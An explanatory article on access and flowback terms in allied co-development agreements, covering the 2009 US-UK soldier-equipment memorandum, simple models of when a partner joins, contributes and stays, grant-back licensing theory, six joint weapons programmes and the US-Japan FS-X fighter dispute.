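# Access and flowback terms in allied co-development of advanced AI systems

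## What access and flowback terms are

When two or more states pay for and design a system together, their agreement contains access terms, which set out what each state may see, use, modify, host and pass on. It may also contain flowback terms, which oblige a state that received technology to give its improvements back to the original supplier. A March 2009 memorandum between the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence, covering equipment that a soldier wears, uses or carries, has a fairly ordinary access clause (State Department, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312*, 2009). Neither ministry may sell or disclose to an outsider any item produced "either wholly or in part" from the project's results unless the other government first consents in writing. They also may not let a firm do so without that consent, even if the firm owns the item. For example,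 a British company that used one of the project's results in a helmet display would need the US government's written consent before selling the display to Norway.

In co-development, a state helps pay for a system's design and carries out part of it, rather than buying a system that somebody else designed. Often one member, the lead state, supplies most of the money or technology and controls most decisions, and the others are its partners. The Pentagon runs sales and cooperation through different offices, with the under secretary for policy overseeing foreign military sales and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment overseeing armaments cooperation (Defense Security Cooperation University, 2024). American agreements are useful examples because the State Department publishes them in a numbered series and the Pentagon drafts them from standard clauses, so much of the wording probably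 recurs across programmes.

### How governments set up a joint programme

The legal basis for an American programme is section 2767 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which allows the president to enter into cooperative projects with NATO members and other friendly countries if each participant bears an "equitable share" of the full cost and receives an equitable share of the results. The statute does not define "equitable", so the parties have to negotiate what it means. A partner may contribute money or equipment and services, but may not draw on US military aid to do so. At least 30 days before the agreement is signed, the president must send Congress a cost estimate, a list of what each member will contribute and, if known, the likely contractors.

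American negotiators work within limits set before talks begin. As the Department of Defense's *International Agreements* page explains, staff may not open talks without written approval, and the responsible office consults the department's lawyers, comptroller and technology security agency. Officials also draw up guidance beforehand on which technologies they will share, which they will withhold and which they might release in altered form. A partner that wants source code should therefore make its case early.

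The two governments then sign a memorandum of understanding. The soldier-equipment memorandum is a framework that commits no money by itself, and every obligation is subject to the availability of funds. Each project under it gets its own arrangement, which fixes the cost shares, the division of work and the rules on disclosure. A steering committee with one official from each side makes decisions unanimously. If the two governments disagree, they may only consult each other and cannot go to a court or tribunal, so a partner whose access stops can appeal only to the government that stopped it.

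Firms own much of the relevant knowledge but do not sign the memorandum, so each government must write the disclosure, security and transfer rules into its contracts and require its contractors to do the same with subcontractors. Bidders must also say, before the award, whether another licence restricts what their government may disclose. Firms in different countries usually share knowledge through a licence, which permits one company to use another's designs or patents on stated conditions. Bohan notes in *Developing Technology with Allies and Partners* that the United States cannot give classified material directly to a foreign company, but can give it to that company's government, which passes it on after vetting.

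Transfers also require export approval. The State Department text opens its chapter on information by stating that success depends on "full and prompt exchange", but the next paragraph makes every transfer subject to the supplier's export control laws. If the supplier restricts what the other side may pass to its contractors, it must promptly tell the other side and consult if the other side objects, but it need not lift the restriction. A memorandum can therefore remain in force after technology transfers under it have stopped.

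States can also cooperate through much simpler arrangements. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes agreements under which countries pay to use each other's test facilities, with no pooled budget, and suggests them as a quick way to start cooperating on military AI. These agreements raise few of the problems covered here because the parties create little together that they could later dispute.

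### Who may use which knowledge

The 2009 memorandum divides all information into two classes. Background information is information "not generated in the performance of this MOU", meaning what a member knew before the programme or learned outside it. Foreground information is what the programme creates.

Both governments receive foreground information free of charge and may use it for "Defense Purposes", which means manufacture or any other use, anywhere in the world, by or for either government's armed forces. A member that holds background information discloses it only on request, and only if that member decides it is necessary or useful to the project. The recipient may use it only for the project.

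Suppose the two ministries jointly design a radio around an existing American signal processor. Britain may use the joint design for its forces as it likes, but it received the processor data only for the project and needs American consent for any other use. The more of a product consists of the lead state's background information, the less a partner gains from the generous right to foreground information. Anyone judging a draft should probably check this proportion before reading the list of rights.

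Third-party transfer means passing programme technology to a state or firm outside the programme. The 2009 definition of an outsider includes any subcontractor incorporated outside the two countries, so even a British company's Italian subsidiary would need clearance. Each government needs the other's consent to transfer foreground information, but the government that supplied background information decides alone whether it can be transferred. Under the memorandum, a government considering a transfer request will take into account whether it would itself sell the same thing to the same buyer. This may help a partner that wants to export, because it makes it awkward for Washington to block a British sale to a country that Washington is supplying. National law and policy still come first.

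Derived technology is technology judged to build on what another member supplied, which brings it under flowback. The soldier-equipment text does not use the term. Its nearest equivalent is items produced "wholly or in part" from foreground information, a phrase that sets no minimum, so one borrowed algorithm in a large system might be enough. Export law can have a similar effect without any clause in the agreement. Bohan reports a complaint by Australian embassy officials about what they call ITAR tainting, after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for military technology. An Australian team develops something, an American partner adds a small fraction of the intellectual property, and the US government then places the whole under its export restrictions, so the Australian developers lose potential sales.

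Workshare is the portion of the paid work that goes to each member's industry. In *International Armament Cooperative Programs*, a US Air War College study, Di Domenico (2006) calls it the most acrimonious part of such programmes and describes two ways to allot it. In the European fighter programme of Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, a country that planned to buy 20 percent of the aircraft received 20 percent of the work. In the F-35 programme, the American-led joint fighter, companies from all member countries had to compete on price and performance. The first method gives a government a definite share of the work to show its parliament. The second should lower costs, but a partner whose firms lose the bidding may leave the programme.

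Freedom of modification is a partner's right and practical ability to change the system without another member's permission or help. According to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006), Britain feared during the F-35 programme that the United States would not release the stealth and avionics technology that other countries needed to maintain and modify the aircraft in service.

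### The rungs of access

For military hardware, access runs roughly from the finished product at the bottom to full control at the top.

| Rung | What the partner receives | What it can do without the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | The system, with instructions for use and upkeep | Operate it and service it |
| Manufacturing data | Drawings, process specifications, tooling | Build identical copies |
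| Design data | Calculations, test results, the reasons for design choices | Work out what a change would do |
| Source code | The human-readable software and the means to compile it | Alter how the system behaves |
| Right to change and export | Written permission | Field its own version and sell it |

The step from manufacturing data to design data is a large one. A factory that builds to print knows how thick a panel is, but may not know why it has that thickness or what breaks if somebody drills a hole in it. For software, the 2009 definition covers source code, algorithms and anything else that would allow somebody to recreate or recompile the program. User manuals and installation instructions fall under a separate heading, so a clause that promises only "software documentation" covers those but not the source code or algorithms.

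The top rung, freedom of modification, is a permission, whereas the lower rungs are things a partner holds, such as source code. A state needs both the permission and the code to modify a system. A state that has the code may still lack the right to change it, and one that has only the right cannot adapt the system when a new threat appears.

Access can also change with the stage of work. Bohan writes that the United States generally cooperates with allies until a technology has been demonstrated, but usually works alone once the technology goes into a specific system. A partner may therefore have seen the early research in depth and still end up as a buyer of the finished product.

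Developing and running an AI model requires a different set of components, namely weights, training code, data and computing power. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The training code is the software that produced the weights. The data include the text, images and computer code from which the model learned, as well as the human judgements and graded exercises used in the later stages of training. Computing power comes from large clusters of specialised chips, which developers need both to train a model and to serve many users. Most customers hold none of these components. They send requests to a hosted service on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the operator can change the service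 or cut it off at any time. A state that relies on such a service is therefore in a weaker position than one that buys a fighter aircraft, because the buyer has physical possession of the aircraft.

### Flowback and its near relatives

Flowback gives the state that supplied a technology a right to later improvements in it. If one state supplies a wing design and another finds a better way to make the wing, the second owes the improvement to the first, even if it paid for the work alone. The standard case is the FS-X, a fighter that Japan developed from the American F-16. Under the milder terms of the 2009 memorandum, each side discloses its foreground information to the other and grants it a permanent, royalty-free licence, for defence use, on inventions made in the project. These terms do not cover what either side later invents outside the project.

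Under a royalty, the recipient pays money, commonly a fee for each unit it makes, and keeps its improvements. Licensors sometimes accept a lump sum, shares in the licensee, or an exchange of data and patent rights on improvements instead, and the last of these is close to flowback. Offsets benefit the buyer. They are purchases or investments that a seller makes in the buyer's country to compensate for the price of a large order. One deal can contain both offsets and flowback. For example, a buyer might gain a factory as an offset and then have to share with the seller whatever the factory's engineers learn. The U.S. Code limits offsets in cooperative projects by requiring the agreement to rule out any demand for workshare or industrial compensation that it does not provide for.

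Flowback terms most closely resemble the grant-back clause in a commercial licence, which gives the licensor rights in the licensee's improvements. Two firms can take a dispute over a grant-back to court, whereas the governments in the soldier-equipment programme can only consult. Under the 2009 memorandum, results that a British contractor delivers go to both governments rather than to a licensor, and the Pentagon may have an American company, quite possibly a competitor, manufacture them for its forces. A firm that expects this has a reason to keep its best ideas out of the project.

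### Four signs of commitment

Access and flowback terms matter because they affect commitment, a partner's observable willingness to pay, to contribute its best technology, to buy the result and to stay when alternatives appear. A partner may be willing to do some of these things but not others. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that Canada signed the memorandum for the production phase in December 2006 and expected to pay more than C$500 million over 44 years, an average of just over C$11 million a year, but had not decided to buy the aircraft. Canadian companies and research institutions had by then won contracts worth about C$157 million, and the government estimated the industrial opportunities at up to $7 billion, so Canada may have agreed to pay more out of interest in the work than in the fighter.

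Purchases are a stronger sign, but only if the partners actually make them. Before the signing, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the eight partners had said they intended to buy 710 aircraft, but that even signing would not oblige them to buy any.

The quality of what a partner contributes is the hardest sign to judge. Each partner decides whether the background information it holds is useful to the project, so it can withhold its best work without breaking any rule. Outsiders have to infer quality from evidence such as whether a partner offers the technology it relies on in its own front-line products or something a generation older.

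The 2009 memorandum makes leaving legally easy, since a member can withdraw on 180 days' notice, or from a single project on 90. It pays its share until the exit date plus any contract costs its departure causes, up to the ceiling agreed for the project, and keeps the information it has received under the original restrictions. Whether a partner stays depends mostly on its outside option, meaning the best it could do without the programme by buying elsewhere, building alone or joining a rival project. A partner with a poor outside option will stay under almost any terms, so the lead state can infer very little from its staying until someone makes it a better offer.

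## Estimating whether a partner will join, contribute and stay

A government can judge a set of terms by comparing what it would gain under them with its outside option. Three calculations show how access and flowback affect that comparison. The numbers are illustrative and use one invented unit of value, so only their relative sizes matter.

### Joining

Let v be the value of a partner's access if it lasts for the whole programme, and p the chance that it does last. The partner pays c towards the programme and loses f through flowback, for example when a competitor in the lead state uses its improvements. Its outside option is worth o. The partner joins if

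p·v − c − f ≥ o

Suppose c is 10, f is 3 and o is 4. Full access is worth 30 to the partner. Graded access, in which the lead state supplies only part of the technology (perhaps the manufacturing data without the source code), is worth 18.

| Offer | Chance that access lasts | p·v − c − f | Decision if o = 4 | Decision if o = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0.9 | 14 | Joins | Joins |
| Graded access | 0.9 | 3.2 | Declines | Declines |
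| Full access | 0.6 | 5 | Joins | Declines |

Graded access falls 0.8 short when o is 4. The lead state could close the gap by cutting what the partner pays to 9.2, or it could waive flowback, which would raise the result to 6.2. Full access with a 0.6 chance of lasting is enough while the partner's alternatives are poor, but a rival project that raises o to 6 would draw the partner away.

When o is 4, the partner accepts full access if the chance of that access lasting is at least 0.57, and graded access if the chance is at least 0.94. A lead state that offers less access therefore has to make it more reliable, and a partner that doubts the lead state's reliability should press for assurances before it negotiates its payment. The formula treats access that ends early as worthless, which undervalues it if the cut-off comes after twenty years of use. A more careful estimate would mainly count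 the risk of losing access in the early years.

Estimates of c can start from a rule of thumb in the literature on arms collaboration: the total cost of a joint project is the cost of a national one multiplied by the square root of the number of partners. Four partners would together pay twice the cost of a national project, so if they split the bill equally, each would pay half of what a national project costs. *Designing and Managing Successful International Joint Development Programs* (Hunter, Sanders and Cohen, 2016), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this rule but notes that it lacks empirical support. A partner's costs also depend on what the others do. When Germany reduced its planned purchases of the A400M, a European military transport aircraft, the renegotiation added £130 million to the programme.

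### Staying

Once the partner has paid, it cannot recover the money by leaving, so c no longer affects the comparison. Suppose the lead state promised full access but supplied only graded access after the partner had spent its 10. Staying is now worth 0.9 × 18 − 3, or 13.2, against an outside option of 4, so the partner stays in a programme it would have refused to join on those terms. This is called lock-in, where a member stays because it would now lose too much by leaving, even though it would not choose the programme again. Lock-in can begin early. At the outset, joining with graded access was worth only 0.8 less than the outside option, so once the partner has paid 0.8 of its 10, staying is worth as much as leaving.

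The lead state could then go further, cutting the value of the access from 18 to about 7.8 or increasing the loss from flowback from 3 to 12.2, before the partner would do better elsewhere. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's past investment to extract better terms. It can hurt the lead state too, because a partner that expects it will discount a promise of full access and may decline an offer the lead state intended to honor.

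A partner's outside option can also shrink after it joins. If a government disbands its design team when it joins, it may no longer be able to build alone by the time it wants to leave. Hunter and colleagues summarise Marc DeVore's history of European arms collaboration since 1953. In the earliest projects, one country's contractor led, and the other members had a reason to leave because they feared losing their own skills and becoming permanent subcontractors. Later projects gave members negotiated shares of the work, which removed much of the incentive to leave but gave firms little reason to be efficient. DeVore thinks governments cannot escape this trade-off.

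One remedy is for the lead state to put something of its own at risk. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how parties make promises credible, called such a stake a hostage. The lead state might rely on a factory in the partner country for a part that it cannot quickly replace, or agree to refund the partner's payments if it restricts access. With a full refund, the partner would again count c when deciding whether to stay. Leaving would give it the refund of 10 plus its outside option of 4, a total of 14, so it would no longer stay for 13.2.

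### Contributing

A partner that joins may still contribute less than it could. Suppose it can invest x in improving the shared technology, and the improvements are worth 8√x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The partner keeps a share k of that value and loses the rest through flowback, so it chooses x to maximize 8k√x − x. Its return on one more unit is 4k/√x, and it stops investing when this falls to 1, at x = 16k².

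| Share the partner keeps (k) | It invests | Value of improvements | Partner's gain after costs | Lead state's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

When the partner's share falls from all to half, its investment drops by three quarters. The lead state gains 8 but the partner loses 12, so together they are worse off by 4. If the lead state left the partner only a quarter, the partner would invest only 1, and the lead state's gain would fall to 6. A negotiator who seeks as much flowback as possible can therefore get less than a moderate clause would have brought.

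A partner that hands over an improvement can still use it, but loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. That loss is large if the lead state's firms sell to the same customers as the partner, and may be close to nothing if they do not. The share k would therefore be higher under a flowback clause that confines the lead state to its own military use than under one that allows the lead state's firms to export.

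Flowback in both directions can restore the partner's incentive to invest. Suppose the lead state also shares its improvements, and these double the productivity of the partner's research, so that it yields 16√x. A partner that keeps half then invests 16, as it did when it kept everything. The total value is 64, and each side receives 32. This works only if the shared knowledge makes the partner's own research more productive. If the lead state instead sent finished improvements worth a fixed 12, the partner would be as well off as it was without flowback, but it would still invest only 4. A partner should therefore ask for design data and test results that its engineers can build on, not only upgraded parts.

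A contract can't solve the problem by requiring the partner to invest 16, because nobody can specify a team's best work in advance or prove later that the team held back. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 theory of ownership deals with such incomplete contracts. In their theory, whoever controls an asset can bargain over whatever the contract leaves open, and so has more reason to invest in it. For a joint programme, this suggests that each partner should own the improvements it is best placed to make and license them to the others.

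### Why a supplier asks for grant-backs

Besides burdening the partner, flowback may make the supplier willing to share better technology. A firm that licenses its best design may help the licensee develop something that makes the design obsolete, a risk known as the boomerang effect. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1999) gives the example of Ampex, the American company that introduced the first commercially viable videotape recorder in 1956 and licensed the technology widely. Sony was the first to mass-market home recorders, and Japanese companies dominated that market by the mid-1980s. Other firms have protected themselves by withholding their best technology. A manager at the biotechnology company Genetics Institute, for example, said that the technology it licensed to outsiders was not its most advanced.

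In Choi's model, the licensor can supply either its core technology or an inferior, peripheral version. The core technology lowers the licensee's production costs, but also gives it a chance of winning the race to develop the next product. If that product is worth 20 and the licensee has a 0.3 chance of winning, sharing the core technology shifts an expected 6 from the licensor to the licensee. Together the two firms still gain from the cheaper production, and an upfront fee could compensate the licensor for its expected loss. Fear of a future competitor therefore can't by itself explain why firms withhold their core technology.

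Choi explains that a court cannot verify which version of the technology the licensor delivered. Once it has the fee, the licensor does better by supplying the peripheral version, and a licensee that foresees this will not pay for the core technology. A royalty on each unit sold helps because the licensor then earns more if the licensee produces efficiently. However, the royalty also raises the licensee's costs, and if it has to be very high, the licensor keeps the core technology to itself. A grant-back clause reduces what the licensor stands to lose from the licensee's later success, so the licensor can share its core technology at a lower royalty.

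Joint programmes have a similar weakness, since a government may be free to hold back its best background information. In the joining example, a partner that refused flowback and received graded access would get 6.2, while one that accepted flowback and received full access would get 14. Flowback is worth accepting if it brings better access, so a partner should link the two in the agreement and name the technology it will receive in return. Choi's result is theoretical, however, and the basic model assumes that the two firms sell in separate markets, which is not true of two countries whose aircraft compete for the same export orders.

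Whether a licensor needs a grant-back before it will license can also depend on the type of improvement. Ambashi, Régibeau and Rockett (2014), in *Grantbacks, Territorial Restraints and the Type of Follow-On Innovation*, distinguish severable improvements, which the licensee can use without the original technology, from non-severable ones, which require it. They model a patent holder that sells at home and licenses a foreign firm to sell abroad. If the improvement is non-severable, the licensor still controls where the licensee may sell, and a grant-back changes neither side's profit. Without a grant-back, the licensee would charge the licensor for the improvement, but the licensor would already have added that amount to the original royalty. If the improvement is severable, the licensee can stop paying royalties and compete in the licensor's home market, so the licensor may refuse to license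 without a grant-back.

The European Union took roughly the opposite approach at the time, treating grant-backs of severable improvements as the more harmful kind. Ambashi and colleagues' result also depends on the licensor's power to confine each firm to its own market. Without that power, they find that the licensor licenses a technology that leads to severable improvements only without a grant-back, and only if trade barriers are high enough. They also assume that the licensee innovates immediately and at no cost, and they take the damage to its incentives as given, so their model cannot measure how much research a grant-back discourages.

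Governments usually require consent for third-party transfers, which has an effect similar to a territorial restriction. If a partner improves software that runs only on the lead state's aircraft, the lead state can already block its export, so flowback adds little protection. The lead state has more reason to ask for flowback of a new manufacturing method that the partner could use in its own next aircraft. Partners will also be most reluctant to hand over this kind of improvement, so most of the argument in negotiations will probably be about it.

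### Evidence from six joint programmes

Hunter and colleagues compared six programmes: the F-35; the M777, a British-designed howitzer for the US Army and Marine Corps; the A400M; NATO's Alliance Ground Surveillance system (AGS), which uses American drones; MEADS, an air defence system developed by the United States, Germany and Italy; and the SM-3 Block IIA, an American and Japanese missile interceptor. They interviewed officials, people from industry and outside experts, and asked them to rate each programme from one to six on eight factors:

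- integration between governments and firms
- the number of participating countries
- whether operational or political needs drove decisions
- how binding the commitments were
- flexibility to change requirements
- how well the members' military needs matched
- whether the aim was leading-edge technology or low unit cost
- whether workshare followed industrial strengths or politics

Technology transfer, the factor closest to access terms, was not among the original eight. The team added it after it came up in interviews, so it has no ratings. The team does not report in the methodology section how it chose the six programmes or how many people it interviewed. All six programmes had attracted enough members to begin, so the study provides little evidence about states that looked at the terms and declined. It is more useful for showing how particular terms worked than for estimating how often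 they work.

MEADS had the strictest exit terms. If the United States had withdrawn before certain development tasks were complete, it would have owed more than the cost of finishing the phase. In 2011 the Pentagon decided not to buy the system, but it kept funding development to the end of that phase. It had already spent $1.5 billion and promised another $804 million. One interviewee thought that MEADS would not have got as far without these terms. They kept the United States, which had paid the largest share, funding development, but could not make it buy the system.

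The SM-3 agreement had no such penalties, and either country could leave at any time. But the missile needed both countries' parts to work as intended, so each country depended on the other. Japan was responsible for the nose cone and the second- and third-stage components, and the United States for the warhead and guidance. Access was so limited that when Mitsubishi Heavy Industries asked the American contractor Raytheon for help, Raytheon could legally say only whether an approach was right or wrong. Japan stayed anyway, probably because it wanted a defence against North Korean missiles and valued the missile more than the knowledge behind it. In the joining formula, a finished product that meets an urgent need can make v high even if the partner learns little.

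The A400M contract instead allowed governments to leave and recover their contributions if the first flight was more than 14 months late. When the aircraft missed a capability target in November 2014, the partners again had the right to leave, and none used it. Their decision to stay is stronger evidence of commitment than it would have been under heavy penalties, although they may have had no better aircraft to buy.

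Hunter and colleagues found that countries often join in the hope of gaining knowledge for their own industries, but that export controls and bureaucracy often disappoint them. They conclude that disappointed partners are more likely to leave. The staying calculation suggests that this risk is greater before members have spent much. Some F-35 partners were unhappy with how little technology they received, yet by 2016 few had left, as one would expect of governments that had already invested heavily. Hunter and colleagues advise governments to base their estimates on gradual increases in trust and sharing, not on a sudden breakthrough. A drafter following this advice would set v according to what the lead state has released in earlier programmes.

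AGS shows what can happen when partners bargain before they commit. European governments rejected an American radar aircraft because it was expensive and they had no prospect of sharing its radar technology. They then had limited interest in a second proposal because they worried about American transfer laws. In 1998 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain began work on their own radar. According to a RAND study cited by Hunter and colleagues, some of them saw it partly as a way to get better terms on the American project. The two projects merged in 2002, but in 2007 defence budgets came under pressure and NATO chose American drones with an existing radar. The Europeans kept the ground stations, though Spain left because its industry received too little work. The members did not sign an agreement until 2009, 14 years after the programme began.

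Hunter and colleagues recommend the approach AGS eventually adopted, in which each side develops a separate component and the parts need little joint design work. The SM-3 programme used the same approach. It reduces the amount of sensitive technology that has to cross a border and leaves each member with something it can use elsewhere. But only these two of the six programmes divided most of the work this way, and AGS did so on its third attempt. The approach also requires partners that can already design a major component, so it does little for a state that joins to learn how to design one.

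### Alliance politics, jobs and prestige

The three calculations leave out several reasons why governments join and stay, including the alliance itself. DeVore and Stai (2019) argue in *When Collaboration Works* that a shared threat motivates governments to push a project through despite opposition from their own armed forces and companies. Allies also gain more from using the same equipment and have more reason to trust one another with supplies. Some AGS members, for instance, had no strong need for the system and took part mainly to be good NATO partners.

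Jobs can matter more to a partner than the technology. Chace (2015) writes in *International Acquisition Programs*, a US Air War College paper, that some F-35 partners cared more about industrial work than about the aircraft's requirements. In at least one case the programme set aside its rule of choosing the best-value supplier and awarded a contract to keep a partner's support, which worried the other partners. Lead states also face pressure to secure jobs at home. The British company that won the M777 howitzer contract, for example, said that 70 percent of manufacturing and assembly would take place in the United States.

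Prestige is harder to measure. AGS officials wanted the programme to look European, and NATO summits sped up its decisions. The procurement contract was signed at the Chicago summit in 2012. Several governments may also want the status of leading the same project, and no division of access can give that status to all of them.

A drafter can add these benefits to the left side of the formula. In the joining example, a political benefit of 1 would raise the value of graded access from 3.2 to 4.2 and bring the partner in. An official who already favours the programme can always justify adding a little more for prestige, so it is safer to estimate political benefits before seeing the terms. Governments also deal with one another across many programmes. One interviewee suggested that if the United States had left MEADS earlier, other defence ministries might have retaliated by cutting their funding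 for the F-35.

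## Writing flowback terms: the FS-X fighter

The six programmes in Hunter and colleagues' comparison provide little evidence about flowback. Japan's FS-X fighter, which became the F-2 in 1996, provides better evidence. Japan paid for the whole programme and led it, with final authority over the aircraft's design, schedule and cost. The United States supplied the F-16 as the starting point and in return claimed the improvements Japan made to it. Congress had its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), follow the programme through the 1990s, so there are figures on what each side handed over and how the other used it.

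### From the 1988 memorandum to the 1990 settlement

Japan wanted to build the FS-X itself. In 1985 the research arm of the Japan Defense Agency, then the country's defence ministry, announced that Japan could develop an advanced fighter, apart from the engine, for about $1 billion. The Pentagon would have preferred to sell Japan an American aircraft but thought a sale highly unlikely, so in 1986 it proposed joint development as a compromise. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), the Pentagon mainly wanted an aircraft that could operate alongside US forces, and pressed for Japanese technology only after Japan had agreed in principle.

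The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 29 November 1988. American firms would receive 40 percent, or about $480 million, of a development budget then estimated at $1.2 billion. The United States would get back, free of charge, any technology that Japan derived from the F-16, and could buy technology that Japan had developed alone. The hardest issue to settle was who would build the wings. Japan at first refused to let General Dynamics, which made the F-16, build any of them, because sharing the work would raise costs. The American side was prepared to abandon the programme over this, and Japan gave way.

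The Pentagon had negotiated almost alone. It gave the Commerce Department a cursory briefing near the end of the talks and then refused to show it the memorandum until mid-December. Members of Congress and the economic agencies objected to the terms, and in February 1989 President George H. W. Bush ordered a review. In an exchange of letters on 28 April, Japan promised American firms about 40 percent of any production work and confirmed that the United States would have access to all the technology in the aircraft.

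Congress then passed a resolution attaching further conditions, Bush vetoed it, and the Senate failed by one vote to override the veto, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992). Meanwhile, contract talks between General Dynamics and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the Japanese prime contractor, broke down in August 1989 over who could use Japanese technology and at what price. The Air Force stopped sending F-16 data to Japan. The governments settled the dispute in another agreement in February 1990, and the first American engineers arrived in March, five months after the planned start.

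### What Japan received and what the United States withheld

Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey had already received the data needed to operate, maintain and build F-16s. Japan also received design data, such as wind-tunnel results, because it could not redesign the wing without them. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that the Air Force reviewed 10,526 documents in the main F-16 data package and cleared 95 percent of them in full or edited form. The share is this high partly because about 7,900 of the documents were drawings that nobody considered sensitive. Of the remaining 2,600 or so, the Air Force withheld 568, more than a fifth.

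Most importantly, the United States withheld the source code for the digital flight control system, the software that keeps an unstable aircraft flyable. It had not released this code to any country, and American officials thought the code could be used directly in commercial aircraft. They offered to have General Dynamics write the FS-X version in the United States. Japan would receive only the object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs, from which engineers cannot learn the program's methods. A few Japanese engineers could watch the development and testing. Japan decided to write its own software instead.

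The Pentagon released an edited version of the source code for the fire control computer, which helps the pilot aim and fire weapons. It said this gave Japan the "know what" but not the "know why". The Commerce Department had wanted to withhold all of the code. During development, Japan received the engines as finished products, with only the data needed to install them.

Japan kept asking for documents the Air Force had refused to release. The Air Force reconsidered about 250 of them and again refused about 200. It then told Mitsubishi to ask for the specific data it needed instead of whole documents. Mitsubishi resubmitted requests for 24 documents, and the Air Force released three in full or edited form, found substitute data for 13 and refused eight. A partner facing a similar refusal can therefore often get what it needs by describing the engineering problem rather than asking for whole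 documents.

### How an item counted as derived

Japan had to hand over all the data and know-how needed to copy any derived technology. It also had to supply a technical outline of non-derived technology, meaning Japan's own. An American company that wanted to use that technology then had to negotiate a licence with the Japanese firm that owned it.

The April 1989 letters named four non-derived systems: the radar, mission computer hardware, inertial navigation system and electronic warfare system. American officials regarded everything else as derived until the two sides agreed otherwise. Japan could ask to have an item reclassified if it showed that American input had been insignificant or absent.

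The wording left plenty of room for dispute. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) describes derived items as "essentially developed from U.S. technical data" and, in the next sentence, as based on such data "in whole or in part". If American data contributed a tenth of the design of a cockpit display, the display would meet the second description but not the first. A tenth may also be too much to call insignificant, so Japan would probably have had to hand over the whole display free of charge.

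When Japan asked to reclassify an item, American officials searched export licences to see what US firms had already sent to Japan, then announced whether they agreed. The United States therefore had a large say in whether it would have to pay for the item. A steering committee with a chairman from each country oversaw the programme, but it could refer disagreements only to more senior officials in the two defence agencies, so neither side could appeal to anyone neutral.

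The licence search was also unreliable. In February 1993 the United States agreed that Japan's radar-absorbing material was non-derived, mainly because the Pentagon had no record of any licence to export such material to Japan. GAO found two, both issued by the Commerce Department, which did not routinely share its records. The Pentagon did not know about these sales when it made its decision, and the exporter said that its Japanese customers could have used the material for the FS-X.

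In December 1993 Japan asked the United States to treat 12 more items as Japanese technology. The United States accepted four in September 1994: the flight control software, a video recorder, a cockpit television sensor and a radio. Japan had written the flight control software without American help after the United States refused to supply its own code, but getting the United States to accept it as Japanese still took nine months. The other eight items were still in dispute when GAO finished its next review in December 1996.

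The two sides also disagreed about what should happen while a request was pending. American officials said Japan had to keep sending data on the disputed items. The Japan Defense Agency withheld data because it believed the items were Japanese. If Japan had sent the data and later won, it could not have taken its secrets back. But the delay left the United States without the data while time ran out on the development phase, when American officials could obtain almost any document on a derived system.

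### The composite wing and the radar

Mitsubishi made its wing from a composite of carbon fibres held in hard resin. In a process called co-curing, workers laid the ribs and spars on the lower skin and heated everything in an oven, so that the parts bonded and needed few metal fasteners. Japan hoped this would make the wing 25 percent lighter than a metal one.

Washington treated the wing technology as derived, although the F-16's wing was aluminium. Much of the first data that General Dynamics received came from tests Mitsubishi had run in 1987, before the memorandum existed. Under the 2009 soldier-equipment memorandum, that data would be background information. Washington probably called the wing derived more for bargaining reasons than for engineering ones, since the Air Force considered it the most valuable technology in the programme.

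In 1990, however, GAO judged that the United States was ahead of Japan in both composites and radar. American engineers had tested the basic co-cured design in the 1970s and rejected it for combat wings because of manufacturing and quality-control problems. The Marine Corps already flew an aircraft with composite wings, though its makers had used fasteners to be surer of the joints. But General Dynamics lagged behind other American manufacturers in composites because the F-16 had few composite parts. It could therefore learn more from Mitsubishi than American industry as a whole.

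General Dynamics started receiving wing data in April 1990 and was impressed by Japan's production drawings and tools. In 1995 Lockheed, which had bought the F-16 business two years earlier, had enough information to build the wing but not to use the technology elsewhere. By 1997 it was generally satisfied. Other American contractors had to wait until the governments settled a dispute over derived data in September 1995. The Pentagon believed it could pass the data to any firm working on a defence programme, while Japanese companies feared this would expose their secrets. Thirteen American companies attended a symposium on the wing in March 1996, but they showed no further interest in the documents. Industry and Air Force officials mostly thought co-curing was far too expensive.

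The radar, an active phased array, was non-derived. It steered its beam electronically using hundreds of small modules that each transmitted and received, and the main difficulty was making the modules cheaply. Japanese officials refused to let American visitors see the radar in 1987 and 1988, but access improved once the agreements were in place. A Pentagon team visited in March 1990 and found the technology more competitive than expected, though it saw no breakthroughs. In August 1992 the Pentagon bought five modules for $4,800 each, plus about $70,000 worth of data and test items. Its laboratory finished the main tests by February 1994 and found that the modules met their specifications and in one area equalled the best American ones.

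GAO's judgement about radar held up fairly well. By 1997 some officials considered the radar for the F-22, the next American fighter, a generation ahead of Japan's, and visiting companies did not think Japan packaged its modules cheaply. The United States had learned this from the visits and from modules it bought for less than $100,000. The purchase did not include the right to manufacture the modules, but it was enough to show whether that right was worth buying.

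Japanese law also limited what the United States could obtain, even though American negotiators had secured a right to buy technology. Mitsubishi Electric, which made the radar, wanted to sell modules to American companies, but Japan generally prohibited military exports. The trade ministry told the company that it would first have to demonstrate a commercial use.

### What reached American firms

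The GAO reports show American firms gaining much more from paid work than from Japanese technology.

| Report | Development cost | American development work | Technology sent to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1990 | $1.2 billion expected | $480 million expected | Brief visits, little data |
| GAO, 1992 | $1.9 billion estimated | 40 percent guaranteed | Wing data and two radar visits |
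| GAO, 1995 | Japan had capped its budget in 1992 | Over $1 billion | Thousands of documents, 11 visits |
| GAO, 1997 | About $14 billion, including production | About $1.2 billion | About 40,000 documents |

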